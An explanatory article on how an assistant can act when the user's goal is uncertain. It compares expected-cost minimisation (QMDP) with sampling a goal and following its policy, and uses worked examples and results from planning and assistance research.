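# Acting when the goal is uncertain: sampling a goal and following its policy, or minimising expected cost across goals

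## The problem of acting for an unknown goal

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, the problem of acting for an unknown goal arises when a helper must choose what to do for someone without knowing what that person is trying to achieve. The helper usually has some idea of the possible goals and how likely each one is, and it can often refine that idea by watching the person. But it has to act in the meantime, and the most helpful action generally depends on the goal. One simple approach is to pick a goal at random, with likelier goals picked more often, and act as if it were the person's goal. Another is to take the action with the lowest average cost across all the goals, weighted by how likely each one is.

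*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem with a robot arm that helps people eat. The user steers a fork held by the arm with a joystick, towards one of several bites of food on a plate. The robot can take over some of the steering, but it is not told which bite the user wants. It could still usefully help from the start, because the fork has to turn to the correct angle and get close to the food whichever bite the user is after. In the feeding experiment, a system that waited until one bite was the clear favourite took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to start helping, and it gave help only 31% of the time.

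The same problem also arises outside robotics. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, built a desktop assistant that offers shortcuts to the folder a user is looking for. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) gives a shopping example in which a language-model assistant fills a cart for a user whose preferences it must infer. In that example, each possible goal is a set of end states that would satisfy the user.

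### When the assistant knows the goal

Both rules build on the easier problem in which the assistant knows the goal. The *state* s describes the situation, for example where the fork is and where the food lies. An *action* a is something the assistant can do, and it leads to a new state, perhaps with some randomness. Each action has a *cost* C_g(s,a), which depends on the goal g and might count seconds or joystick movements. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. This setup is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

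The immediate cost of an action is a poor guide on its own, since a cheap step now can make the rest of the job expensive. The useful quantity is the *Q-value*, or cost-to-go, which counts everything from here to the end:

Q_g(s,a) = C_g(s,a) + the expected value of V_g(s′), where V_g(s′) = the lowest Q_g(s′,a′) over all actions a′.

Here s′ is the next state, and Q_g(s,a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible for goal g. Lower values are better, unlike in much of the literature, which uses rewards instead of costs. The *goal policy* π_g takes the action with the lowest Q_g in each state.

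The person also keeps acting, so Fern and colleagues include the person's next action in the transition. The assistant acts, the person responds as someone with goal g would, and the next state is the one reached after both actions. The Q-value can therefore include the effort the person will still have to make.

### Working out the goal by watching

When the assistant does not know the goal, it holds a probability b(g) for each possibility. These probabilities are the *goal posterior*, and the assistant revises them by Bayes' rule each time the person does something. If the person takes action u in state s, then

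new b(g) = b(g) × P(u | s, g) ÷ the sum of the same product over all the goals.

P(u | s, g) is the probability that a person with goal g would take action u in state s. Suppose goals A and B are equally likely, and a person would step left 80% of the time with goal A and 20% of the time with goal B. If the person steps left, the probability of A rises to 0.8. A second left step with the same probabilities raises it to about 0.94.

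The 80% and 20% have to come from a model of the person. A common model assumes that people are roughly efficient. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) make the probability of an action proportional to exp(−βQ), where Q is the action's cost and β expresses how efficient the person is. With β = 1, an action that costs one unit more than another is about 2.7 times less likely. Their assistant also treats what the person says as evidence, using a language model to estimate how likely a sentence is under each plan.

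The assistant should not count its own behaviour as evidence of the person's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an assistant that has stood still so far. If it interprets its own inaction as part of a joint plan with the person, it will conclude that the person must have a goal that requires no help. Javdani and colleagues guard against a similar loop, in which a robot moves towards the goal it already favours and then treats that movement as confirmation.

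The posterior moves slowly when people with different goals would act in similar ways. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot helping a person build one of two block shapes. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only efficient move for the first shape, but one of two equally efficient moves for the second. If the robot assumes that the builder is perfectly efficient and ignores the robot, seeing that move only doubles the odds of the first shape. A robot that initially gave the first shape a probability below one-third will therefore still assign the second a higher probability, even though the person has made the most telling move available.

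### The goal as a hidden part of the state

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state. The assistant's problem is a special case in which the assistant sees everything except the goal, and the goal stays the same throughout the episode. Fern and colleagues call this a hidden-goal MDP. They picture it as a set of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, that all share the same states. The assistant is placed in one of them at the start of the episode and is not told which. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) lists "hidden-model MDP" and "contextual MDP" among the names for essentially this model.

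This setup assumes that the assistant has a fixed model of how the person behaves. If the person chooses actions partly to teach the assistant, and the assistant knows it, the two are playing an assistance game, in which each side's best behaviour depends on the other's. Fixing a model of the person turns the game back into a POMDP.

What would the best possible assistant do? It cannot base its choice on the goal, but it can base it on the goal posterior, which summarises everything it has observed that bears on the goal. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain the general trick: treat the belief itself as part of the state, and solve the resulting MDP. For a hidden goal this gives

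V(s,b) = the minimum over actions a of [ Σ_g b(g) C_g(s,a) + the expected value of V(s′,b′) ].

The important term is b′, the posterior the assistant will hold after seeing what happens next. Planning that accounts for how the assistant's beliefs will change is called *belief-space planning*. An action can be worth taking because it makes progress, because it reveals information, or both. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the method needs no separate category for information-gathering actions, since in general every action has both kinds of effect.

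Done exactly, belief-space planning gives the lowest expected cost that any assistant can reach with the same prior and the same model of the person. An assistant that knew the goal from the start could do better, but nobody can demand that of one that doesn't. That is why belief-space planning is the standard of comparison for simpler rules. (If the prior or the model is wrong, the guarantee goes with it.)

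### Why exact planning is usually too expensive

Planning under uncertainty is difficult because it can take so much computation. A plan has to specify a first action, then a second action for each thing the assistant might observe, then a third for each pair of observations, and so on. Kaelbling and colleagues call this a policy tree. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 3 one-step trees, 27 two-step trees, about 14 million four-step trees and about 600 trillion five-step trees. Good algorithms discard most of these, but the worst case still takes a great deal of computation. Planning is much easier when the assistant knows the goal. If the numbers of states, actions and steps are all at most K, ordinary dynamic programming needs on the order of K⁴ operations, according to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026).

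*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2008) summarises the classic results on how hard POMDPs are to solve. Solving one over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

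Fern and colleagues proved that acting for a hidden goal is still PSPACE-complete in the worst case, even though so little is hidden and the goal never changes. This holds even when the world itself contains no randomness. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The puzzle is a formula made of many clauses, and the person's hidden goal is to make one particular clause true. The assistant and the person take turns setting the variables, and the person sets theirs by flipping coins. The assistant can guarantee success only if it can make every clause true however the coins fall, and deciding whether it can is a known PSPACE-complete problem.

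This proof is a bit less discouraging than it sounds, because the person in it flips coins and so reveals nothing about their goal until the end, when it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues themselves call such cases pathological and say that real users often reveal their goals quickly.

Practical cases are still hard. The feeding robot has continuous positions and movements and updates its help 50 times a second. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions. Earlier work on such problems had used fewer than 20 goals.

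No one solves a problem of that size exactly, so researchers approximate. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) notes that most of the leading POMDP planners now search through randomly sampled futures while the agent is acting. The Minecraft assistant similarly combines a tree search with a neural network that predicts rewards and the person's next actions. Working with a simulated builder, it cut the builder's own block placements and removals from about 200 to 158 per house, and built about 27% of the house itself. Good approximate planning is therefore possible at scale for those who can train a large model first. For the general case, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still describe exact planning during the interaction as intractable. They also identify a special class of problems in which a single move by the person can reveal the goal, and for these a method that needs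 little computation is exact.

### Two cheaper rules and one example

Both simple rules avoid planning over how beliefs might change. They need only the current posterior over goals and the solutions to the known-goal problems, which are ordinary MDPs.

The *expected-cost rule*, known as QMDP, takes the action that minimises Σ_g b(g) Q_g(s,a). The *goal-sampling rule*, a form of Thompson sampling, draws a goal g from the posterior and follows π_g.

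A small example is enough to separate them. There are two possible goals, A and B, and three actions. L heads left, which is right for A. R heads right, which is right for B. M goes up the middle, a slight detour in either case. These are the costs-to-go:

| Action | If the goal is A | If the goal is B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L | 4 | 20 |
| R | 20 | 4 |
| M | 6 | 6 |

Let p be the probability of A, so B has probability 1 − p. At p = 0.5, the expected cost of L is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 12. The expected cost of R is also 12, and that of M is 6, so minimising expected cost means choosing M.

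The goal-sampling rule never takes M, because it considers only one goal at a time and M is not the best action for either. Half the time it draws A and takes L, and half the time it draws B and takes R. Its cost is 4 when the draw is right and 20 when it is wrong. The example shows that two assistants with identical beliefs and Q-values can act differently. It doesn't show that the expected-cost rule is better in general, because it includes a good compromise by design.

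### Three things that "averaging" can mean

"Averaging" over the goals can refer to at least three different operations, so saying that one rule averages and the other doesn't is ambiguous.

The expected-cost rule averages *values*. It computes the average Q-value of each action, weighted by the goal probabilities, and chooses the best action. Averaging *policies* means averaging the probabilities with which the goal policies take each action, and then drawing an action from that mixture. In the example, this gives L and R a probability of 0.5 each and M a probability of zero, exactly as goal sampling does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their goal-sampling method as averaging over policies, though in practice it draws one goal and follows its policy.

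Chourasia and Singla (2019), in *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory*, describe similar choices for a learning agent that must combine several competing estimates of the Q-values. They compare the methods to voting rules. Averaging the values is like adding up every voter's scores for each candidate, while following one randomly chosen estimate is like letting one randomly drawn ballot decide.

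Averaging the actions themselves, by taking the mean of what the goal policies would do, only makes sense when actions are numbers, such as steering angles. Even then, it can fail badly. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that learn to copy demonstrations in which some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. A robot trained to output the average action steers into the obstacle.

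The expected-cost rule chooses M in the example because M's expected cost is 6, compared with 12 for L or R, not because M lies between them. If M cost 15 under both goals, the rule would choose L or R instead, but a robot that averaged its steering angles would still drive straight up the middle.

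## Minimising expected cost across goals: the QMDP approximation

*Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) gave the expected-cost rule its usual name, QMDP. The Q stands for the Q-values and MDP for the fully observed problem they come from. The rule applies to POMDPs in general, where the hidden variable might be a robot's position or a patient's disease.

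### The rule step by step

An assistant that uses the rule does the first step once, ahead of time, and then repeats the others until the job is finished:

1. For each possible goal g, solve the ordinary MDP in which g is known, and store Q_g(s,a) for every state and action.
2. In the current state s, take each available action a in turn, multiply each Q_g(s,a) by b(g), and add up the products.
3. Carry out the action with the smallest total.
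4. Observe the new state and what the person did, and update the posterior with Bayes' rule.
5. Go back to step 2.

In the earlier example with actions L, R and M, the rule chose M at p = 0.5. Suppose the person now steps left twice before the assistant has to act. The first step raises p to 0.8, which makes the expected cost of L 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.2, so the assistant would still choose M. The second step raises p to about 0.94 and lowers the expected cost of L to about 4.9, so the assistant goes left. The choice switches from M to L at p = 0.875, where both have an expected cost of 6.

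### How much computation it takes

Nearly all the computation is in the first step. In the survey *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Hauskrecht (2011, first published in 2000) puts one pass of the standard solution method at the order of |A||S|² operations, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. The assistant has to do this for each goal, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of goals. With 20 goals, 6 actions and 1,000 states, one pass for every goal takes on the order of 120 million operations in total, which is very little for a modern computer. Each decision afterwards takes only 120 multiplications and some additions.

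The example shows why each decision takes so little computation. The expected cost of each action is a straight line when plotted against p: 20 − 16p for L, 4 + 16p for R, and a constant 6 for M. The expected-cost rule chooses the action whose line is lowest at the current p, and needs only one line per action. Exact planning also produces straight lines (or flat surfaces, with more than two goals), but it needs one for every policy tree that might be best for some posterior, and the number of possible trees grows very quickly with each extra step.

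When there are far too many goals to list, the assistant can keep a random sample of them, drawn from the posterior, and average over the sample. In *Open World Planning for Robots via Hindsight Optimization*, Kiesel, Burns and colleagues used a similar method for a simulated rescue robot that enters a building without knowing the floor plan or where the victims are. They counted roughly 10^52 possible maps, with about 10^13 ways to place ten victims on each. Their planner, a close relative of QMDP, averaged over 256 sampled buildings, and the slowest decision in each run took 2.7 seconds on average.

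Sampling can miss a rare goal that matters a lot. A goal with a probability of one in a thousand will be missing from 256 independent samples about 77% of the time. If some action would be disastrous under that goal, the assistant's average cost for that action will usually leave the disaster out.

### The hidden assumption

In the formula in step 2, Q_g(s,a) is the cost of taking action a and *then acting optimally for goal g*, which the assistant can only do if it knows that g is the goal. By averaging these costs, the assistant plans as though it must choose one action without knowing the goal and will then be told what it is.

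If this is what actually happens, the rule is exactly optimal, and the proof is short. Suppose the assistant takes action a in state s, arrives in s′ and learns the goal. The best it can do from there is to follow π_g, which costs V_g(s′) on average. Its expected total cost is therefore

Σ_g b(g) [ C_g(s,a) + the expected value of V_g(s′) ] = Σ_g b(g) Q_g(s,a).

This is the quantity that the rule minimises, so no other first action can do better.

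If the assistant is never told the goal, it has to follow a plan that depends only on what it observes. When the goal is g, that plan costs at least V_g(s′) from the next state onwards, because V_g(s′) is the lowest cost that even someone who knew the goal could achieve. The QMDP sum is therefore optimistic, in that it can underestimate an action's true expected cost but never overestimate it.

The table of costs in the example already contains some of this optimism. The cost of 20 for L when the goal is B assumes the assistant realises its mistake after one step and turns round. If it takes longer to notice, the real cost is higher.

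The proof also shows when the optimism does no harm. The estimate is exact if one plan is optimal under every goal that remains possible, since knowing the goal would not change the plan. It is also exact for the last decision in a task, because no decisions follow it. Even a badly wrong estimate leads to the right choice if it is wrong by the same amount for every action, because only the ranking of the actions matters.

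Assuming that the assistant is about to learn the goal does do harm when an action looks good only because of that assumption. We can add a fourth action to the example, W (waiting), which costs 1.5 per step. For simplicity, we assume that the person can finish the job alone from the middle, so M costs 6 even if the assistant never learns the goal. The Q-value of waiting is 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 under either goal, since an assistant that knows the goal can finish for 4. At p = 0.5 the rule therefore chooses W over M.

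If the person then does something that gives the goal away, waiting was the right decision. But if the person does nothing informative, the posterior stays at 0.5, the sums come out the same, and the assistant waits again. After four steps it has spent 6, as much as M would have cost altogether, and it is still where it started. Updating the posterior does not fix this, because the assistant makes the same assumption again at every step. (The Guessing problem, which comes up later, has the same trap in it.)

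A simple remedy is to look one step further ahead. For each action, the assistant works out which posteriors could follow, applies the QMDP formula to each, and averages the results. If waiting reveals nothing, its estimated cost is now 1.5 for this step plus 5.5 for the next, or 7 in total, so the assistant correctly chooses M. This *lookahead* version takes more computation at each decision. It also only postpones the assumption by one step, so the assistant would again wrongly choose to wait if waiting had a slightly lower cost.

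### How optimistic is it?

Hauskrecht compared QMDP with other approximations and proved that their estimates always come in a fixed order. His paper uses rewards, so his overestimates of reward correspond to underestimates of cost here. In terms of costs, the estimates in the following table never decrease from top to bottom.

| Estimate | What the agent supposedly learns for free |
| --- | --- |
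| Fully observed MDP | The hidden state, before it chooses an action |
| QMDP | The hidden state, after one action |
| Fast informed bound | After each action, the state it was in *before* that action |
| Exact value | Nothing beyond its real observations |

At each step down the table, the agent has less information, so its expected cost can't fall. In the top row, it picks the best action for each goal separately, which costs 4 in the original three-action example. Under QMDP, it must commit to one action for all the goals before it learns which goal is the true one, and this raises the cost to 6 at p = 0.5. Under the fast informed bound, which Hauskrecht introduced, it chooses its next action using slightly out-of-date information. In the exact problem, it is never given the missing information.

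The ordering also follows from simple algebra. All four formulas contain a sum over what the agent doesn't know and a minimum over its choices, and they differ in which comes first. Choosing separately in each case and then averaging never gives a higher expected cost than averaging first and choosing once. Hauskrecht proves the ordering by moving the minimum outwards past one sum after another.

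The fast informed bound improves on QMDP when the hidden state keeps changing. For example, a robot that learns which room it was in a moment ago may still not know which room it is in now. But if the goal never changes, learning what it was a moment ago also tells the assistant what it is now. The fast informed bound and QMDP therefore give identical values when the assistant can see everything except a fixed goal.

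Researchers still work on this family of bounds, mainly because good solvers use them to rule out plans. In *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025) delay the free information by two steps instead of one, and develop two refinements that tighten the bound further but take more computation. On one maintenance problem, the two-step bound cut the time a leading solver needed from 616 seconds to 106.

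Their results also give an idea of how far off QMDP can be. For Hallway2, a 92-state robot-navigation benchmark that goes back to Littman and colleagues, Krale and colleagues report a fast informed bound of 0.98, in rewards, so QMDP's estimate must be at least that high. The best policy their solver found in 20 minutes was worth only 0.34, and their tightest bound shows that no policy can be worth more than 0.88. QMDP's estimate is therefore too high here, possibly by a factor of almost three.

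The new bounds help less when the hidden goal is fixed. With a two-step delay, the assistant has to choose two actions before it learns the goal, and then it knows everything, which gives the same value as one step of lookahead with QMDP. Krale and colleagues also found little improvement on benchmarks where all the uncertainty is present at the start. On the smaller version of RockSample, in which a rover collects rocks of unknown quality, the old bound and all three new ones were 18.3. On the larger version, the bound fell only from 28.5 to 27.2, while the best policy found was worth 20.9.

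### How well it works in practice

Estimates can be far too optimistic and still rank the actions correctly, so we need experiments as well as the bounds to tell whether QMDP is a good way to choose actions.

Littman and colleagues tested several simple methods, including QMDP, on a set of very small POMDPs, and all of them found nearly optimal policies. None of these methods could solve a somewhat larger and noisier problem based on robot navigation. The researchers succeeded on that problem by starting from the QMDP values and then adjusting them by learning from simulated experience.

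Hauskrecht's main test was a maze of 20 rooms in which the robot doesn't know where it is. It can move in four directions, but 30% of its moves don't go as intended. It can also use a turn to check for walls, with sensors that are right between 75% and 89% of the time. Reaching the target room earns 150 points, compared with 4 for an ordinary move that doesn't hit a wall and 2 for checking. None of the three exact methods tried on this maze got close to the optimum, so the experiment compares the approximations only with each other.

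Hauskrecht simulated 2,000 runs of 60 steps for each method. Plain QMDP was the fastest of the methods based on the fully observed MDP, and a step of lookahead improved its score. The fast informed bound did better still on average. A version of Littman and colleagues' learning approach, again starting from the QMDP values, also beat QMDP, and by a clear margin when neither used lookahead.

Some methods that store values for a selection of beliefs and estimate the values in between gave much tighter bounds than QMDP but chose actions less well. Hauskrecht's explanation is that good control depends mostly on the shape of the value function, meaning how the values of different beliefs compare. These methods estimated the overall level of the values more accurately but distorted the shape. So a tighter bound doesn't guarantee better decisions, and the large error on Hallway2 doesn't by itself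 prove that QMDP acts badly there.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to hidden goals. Hauskrecht warns against ranking the methods from one maze, and the maze differs from an assistance problem in two important ways. The robot's moves can go astray, so it keeps losing information about its position, whereas a person's goal stays fixed and evidence about it accumulates. The maze also doesn't include a person who responds to what the robot does. I expect the assumption behind QMDP to do less damage when people reveal their goals quickly, but the maze results can't be used to estimate how quickly they do.

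Hauskrecht also points out that QMDP can choose actions that gain information, contrary to a common simplification. Littman and colleagues had noted that in some problems it never does. QMDP assumes that all uncertainty is about to be resolved anyway, so it gives no value to the information itself, but it can still choose such an action for other reasons. In the example, it chooses to wait because waiting puts off a costly commitment.

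### Hindsight optimisation

*Hindsight optimisation* is easy to confuse with QMDP because both use information that the agent doesn't have yet. QMDP plans as if the agent will soon know the hidden state, while hindsight optimisation plans as if the agent will also know how every future chance event will turn out.

Kiesel and colleagues trace the method to scheduling and networking problems, from which others brought it into planning. In their version, the robot samples possible worlds that fit what it knows so far. For each action it could take now, it finds the lowest-cost way to finish the job in each sampled world, as if it could see that world completely. It then averages those costs and takes the action with the lowest average. Ideally, the robot would look for the plan with the lowest average cost, but it instead averages the costs of the best plans for each world, which are chosen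 using knowledge it doesn't yet have.

QMDP and hindsight optimisation can disagree even when the goal is known. Suppose an assistant has to get something to an upper floor. The stairs cost 5, and walking to the two lifts costs 1. One lift will go straight up, at a cost of 2, and the other will stop at every floor, at a cost of 10, but which is which is settled at random, with equal odds, only after the assistant has stepped into one. Since the goal is known, QMDP is exact. It calculates an expected cost of 1 + 6 = 7 for the lifts and chooses the stairs. In hindsight optimisation, each sampled future already fixes which lift will be slow, so the planner always picks the fast one. It calculates a cost of 1 + 2 = 3 for the lifts and chooses them.

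Hindsight optimisation is therefore at least as optimistic as QMDP, and it has the same trouble with gathering information. If a plan is made with the rotten eggs already identified, there is no reason to smell them. Kiesel and colleagues got around this by requiring the robot to first check any guessed fact that its plan relies on.

With this condition, the method did well in the researchers' tests. One was a standard planning puzzle about making a three-egg omelette when some of the eggs may be bad. With half of the eggs bad on average and 256 samples, the planner had a lower median cost than a hand-written controller. In the simulated rescue task, the hand-written controller was slightly better when victims could be anywhere, but the planner did better when it was given the part of the building they were likely to be in. These results are good evidence for the method combined with the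 checking condition, but they don't show how well the method would work without that condition.

QMDP and hindsight optimisation give the same Q-values when only the goal is uncertain, provided hindsight optimisation weights all the goals by the posterior instead of relying on a small sample. If every action has a predictable result, and the person's responses are predictable once the goal is known, then fixing the goal fixes the whole future. Hindsight optimisation then has no other chance events to treat as known in advance. The two methods also agree when there is some randomness but the best plan for each goal is the same however it turns out. The same rule can therefore go by both names. Javdani and colleagues put "hindsight optimization" in the title of their shared-autonomy paper, but their method averages Q-values over the user's possible goals, as QMDP does.

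People are rarely that predictable. In the model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use, a person with a known goal still sometimes chooses inefficient actions. QMDP averages over these mistakes when it computes each Q-value. Hindsight optimisation would determine them in advance, so the assistant would plan as if it knew exactly when the person would make one.

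## Sampling a goal and following its policy

Sampling a goal takes much less calculation than QMDP. The assistant updates the goal posterior as before, draws one goal g with probability b(g), and takes the action that the goal policy π_g would take in the current state. It doesn't compare costs or consider what will happen if it has drawn the wrong goal.

Goal sampling reduces computation most when there are many possible goals. QMDP needs Q-values for every goal, or at least for a good sample of them. With goal sampling, the assistant can draw a goal first and then plan only for that one.

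### The probability of each action

Let π_g(a|s) be the probability that the goal policy takes action a in state s. If each goal has a single best action, this is 1 for that action and 0 for all the others. The assistant ends up taking action a whenever it draws a goal whose policy then takes a, so the overall probability is

P(a|s) = Σ_g b(g) π_g(a|s).

Sampling a goal and following its policy draws an action from the policy mixture without calculating the mixture. In the example with actions L, R and M, an assistant that gives goal A a probability of 0.8 goes left 80% of the time and right 20%. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shaking the foundations* that sampling is easier when the sum that defines the mixture has too many terms.

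### From drug trials to goals

Thompson sampling is named after William R. Thompson, who described it in a 1933 paper. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) describes the problem it addressed. Doctors want to find out which of two drugs is better while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. Suppose the results so far make it 70% likely that the first drug is better. Thompson suggested giving that drug to 70% of the next patients and the other drug to 30%. This keeps doctors from abandoning a good drug after a run of bad luck, and fewer and fewer patients receive the worse drug as results accumulate.

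Psychologists call this pattern probability matching. People and animals predicting random events often guess each outcome about as often as it occurs, which is a mistake if they know the probabilities. If a light appears on the left 70% of the time, someone who always guesses left is correct 70% of the time. Someone who guesses left 70% of the time is correct only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

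Thompson's doctors have a good reason to accept some wrong guesses, because every patient who takes the second drug adds to what they know about it. An assistant may not have this reason. If the person's own actions will reveal the goal whatever the assistant does, the assistant learns nothing extra by pursuing the less likely goal. The best-known guarantees for Thompson sampling also assume a long series of choices whose results the agent can learn from, so they don't apply to helping someone once.

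### Rules that are easy to confuse with it

Three other rules use the goal policies and the posterior. The *most-likely-goal rule* follows the policy of the goal with the highest probability. *Voting* adds up b(g) over the goals whose policies recommend each action, then takes the action with the largest total. *Action averaging* takes the mean of the recommended actions, weighted by b(g).

The first two are easiest to compare in a slightly different example. Suppose goal B is split into two goals, B1 and B2, such as two bowls next to each other on the right, each with the same costs as B. Goal A has a probability of 0.4, and B1 and B2 have 0.3 each.

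| Rule | What the assistant does |
| --- | --- |
| Most-likely-goal | L |
| Voting | R |
| Goal-sampling | L 40% of the time, R 60% |
| Expected-cost | M |

The most-likely-goal rule chooses L because A is the most likely single goal. If the designer had listed the two bowls on the right as one goal, that goal would have had a probability of 0.6 and the rule would have chosen R. The other three rules make the same choice however the designer lists the bowls. The most-likely-goal rule's dependence on the listing is a serious weakness, because there is often no natural way to decide whether "the bowls on the right" is one goal or two.

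Voting picks the most probable action in the policy mixture, so it gives the assistant the best chance of doing what someone who knew the goal would do now. In the example, that person would choose R with probability 0.6, so voting matches them 60% of the time. Goal sampling matches them 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of the time. By the same arithmetic, goal sampling can never beat voting on this measure, so an argument for sampling needs a different justification.

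Action averaging can produce a movement that no goal calls for, as when the robot in the earlier example steers into the obstacle. Sometimes, though, the mean is a sensible compromise. If the Q-value for each goal rises with the square of the distance between the action and the best action for that goal, at the same rate for every goal, then the weighted mean is exactly the action with the lowest expected cost. If there is an obstacle straight ahead, the costs have a peak in the middle and the mean no longer minimises expected cost. Goal sampling is safer in that case, since every movement it produces is right for at least one goal.

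### The argument for the mixture

So far the goal-sampling rule looks like a shortcut. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, argued that it is the solution to a well-defined problem. They were writing about controllers for unknown environments, but the argument carries over to unknown goals. It has four premises:

1. For each goal there is a policy worth copying, namely π_g.
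2. An assistant that doesn't know the goal should behave as much as possible like one that does.
3. The right measure of the difference between them is the relative entropy from the informed policy to the assistant's policy.
4. Because the assistant doesn't know the goal, it should minimise the average of this difference, with the goal posterior as the weights.

The *relative entropy* from π_g to the assistant's policy π is

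D(π_g‖π) = Σ_a π_g(a) log[π_g(a) / π(a)].

The relative entropy is zero when the two policies are identical. It grows as π gives less probability to actions that π_g takes, and it is infinite if π gives any of them zero probability. With logarithms to base 2, it is the average number of extra bits per action needed to record the actions of π_g using an efficient code designed for the actions of π.

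The derivation takes only a few lines. Let m(a) = Σ_g b(g) π_g(a), the policy mixture. Splitting the logarithm gives

Σ_g b(g) D(π_g‖π) = (a term that doesn't contain π) − Σ_a m(a) log π(a).

The assistant can only affect the last sum. For any π,

− Σ_a m(a) log π(a) = − Σ_a m(a) log m(a) + D(m‖π).

Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are the same, so the policy mixture, π = m, is the unique minimiser.

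Ortega and Braun call the resulting procedure the *Bayesian control rule*. They started from prediction, where a forecaster minimises expected relative entropy by averaging the forecasts of all the hypotheses, weighted by each hypothesis's probability. This is ordinary Bayesian prediction, and the control rule extends the same calculation to actions.

### Is it right to copy the informed policy?

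The mathematics is sound, so any objection has to be to the premises. The second is the obvious one to doubt, as the middle route in the example shows. Suppose goals A and B are equally likely and the assistant always takes M, which someone who knew the goal would never do. This policy gives zero probability to both L and R, so its relative entropy is infinite and the criterion ranks it as badly as possible. The mixture's relative entropy is only one bit, but its expected cost is 12, compared with 6 for always taking M.

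This happens because costs do not appear in the criterion and affect the result only through the choice of each π_g. If going the wrong way cost 2,000 instead of 20, the goal policies and their mixture would be the same.

Copying an informed person works poorly when the best action under uncertainty is one that an informed person has no reason to take. Someone who doesn't know whether they will travel next week may be wise to pay extra for a refundable ticket, even though they would never do so if they knew either way.

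A forecaster has no option equivalent to the refundable ticket. A forecast has to cover everything that might happen, and giving no probability to the true outcome is a bad error, whereas an assistant has to take one action and accept its consequences. The premise that works so well for prediction therefore needs a separate defence for action.

The third premise matters just as much. Relative entropy isn't symmetric, so measuring it in the other direction, from the assistant's policy to the informed one, gives a different answer. Minimising Σ_g b(g) D(π‖π_g) leads to

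π(a) proportional to exp( Σ_g b(g) log π_g(a) ).

This averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. Now suppose each goal policy is slightly noisy and takes an action with probability proportional to exp(−βQ_g), the same form that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use for people. The logarithm of π_g(a) is then −βQ_g(s,a) plus a constant, and the formula becomes

π(a) proportional to exp( −β Σ_g b(g) Q_g(s,a) ).

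The sum in the exponent is the expected cost that QMDP minimises, so this is a noisy version of the expected-cost rule. With β = 1 and equally likely goals, an assistant using this noisy rule takes M 99.5% of the time, while one using the policy mixture built from the same noisy policies takes M 12% of the time. Both assistants try to stay close to the informed policies and differ only in the direction they measure the distance.

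Ortega and Braun chose the direction that penalises the assistant for leaving out actions an informed agent would take. The reverse direction, which penalises it for taking actions an informed agent would avoid, seems more suitable when the aim is to avoid serious mistakes.

Ortega and Braun do not claim that their rule minimises expected cost, and they say it is not Bayes-optimal. They suggest seeing it either as a principled method with a different objective or as a heuristic approximation to the usual one. In their 2013 paper, they give two reasons for not insisting on the usual objective. The computation needed for exact planning grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the agent has to settle on a complete plan before it has any evidence that its model is right, which they regard as risky.

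The first reason is a good argument for using a method that needs less computation than exact planning, but QMDP also needs less. The second reason is stronger. An assistant that randomises will sometimes try what its model considers unlikely, which helps if the model is wrong. However, the goal-sampling rule uses the same prior and the same model of the person, so errors in them affect it too.

The case for the mixture is stronger when nobody knows the costs. A designer may have recordings of experts pursuing different goals but no way to quantify their mistakes. The designer then can't compute expected costs but can still use the mixture, which needs only the experts' policies.

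### Why the assistant's own actions are not evidence

The derivation above covers a single step. Over several steps, the assistant has to decide what to do with the record of its own past actions, which is easy to get wrong.

Ortega and colleagues use a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. An agent has a perfect model of this expert but doesn't know where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of one-half. It picks a box at random using these probabilities and gets box 1. If it updates its beliefs as though the expert had picked box 1, it becomes certain that the prize is there. It would have become just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

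An expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is because the prize's location caused it, but the agent's own choice is not evidence, since a random number caused it. Ortega and Braun compare the agent to a statistician who simulates the next data point from her own model and would never add it to her data as if she had observed it. In the theory of causality, such an action is an *intervention*, meaning that the agent sets a variable directly and so cuts its link to its usual causes.

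Let o be whatever happens after the action, including the person's response. The mistaken update multiplies b(g) by

π_g(a|s) × P(o | g, s, a),

and the correct update leaves out the first factor:

new b(g) = b(g) × P(o | g, s, a) ÷ the sum of the same product over all the goals.

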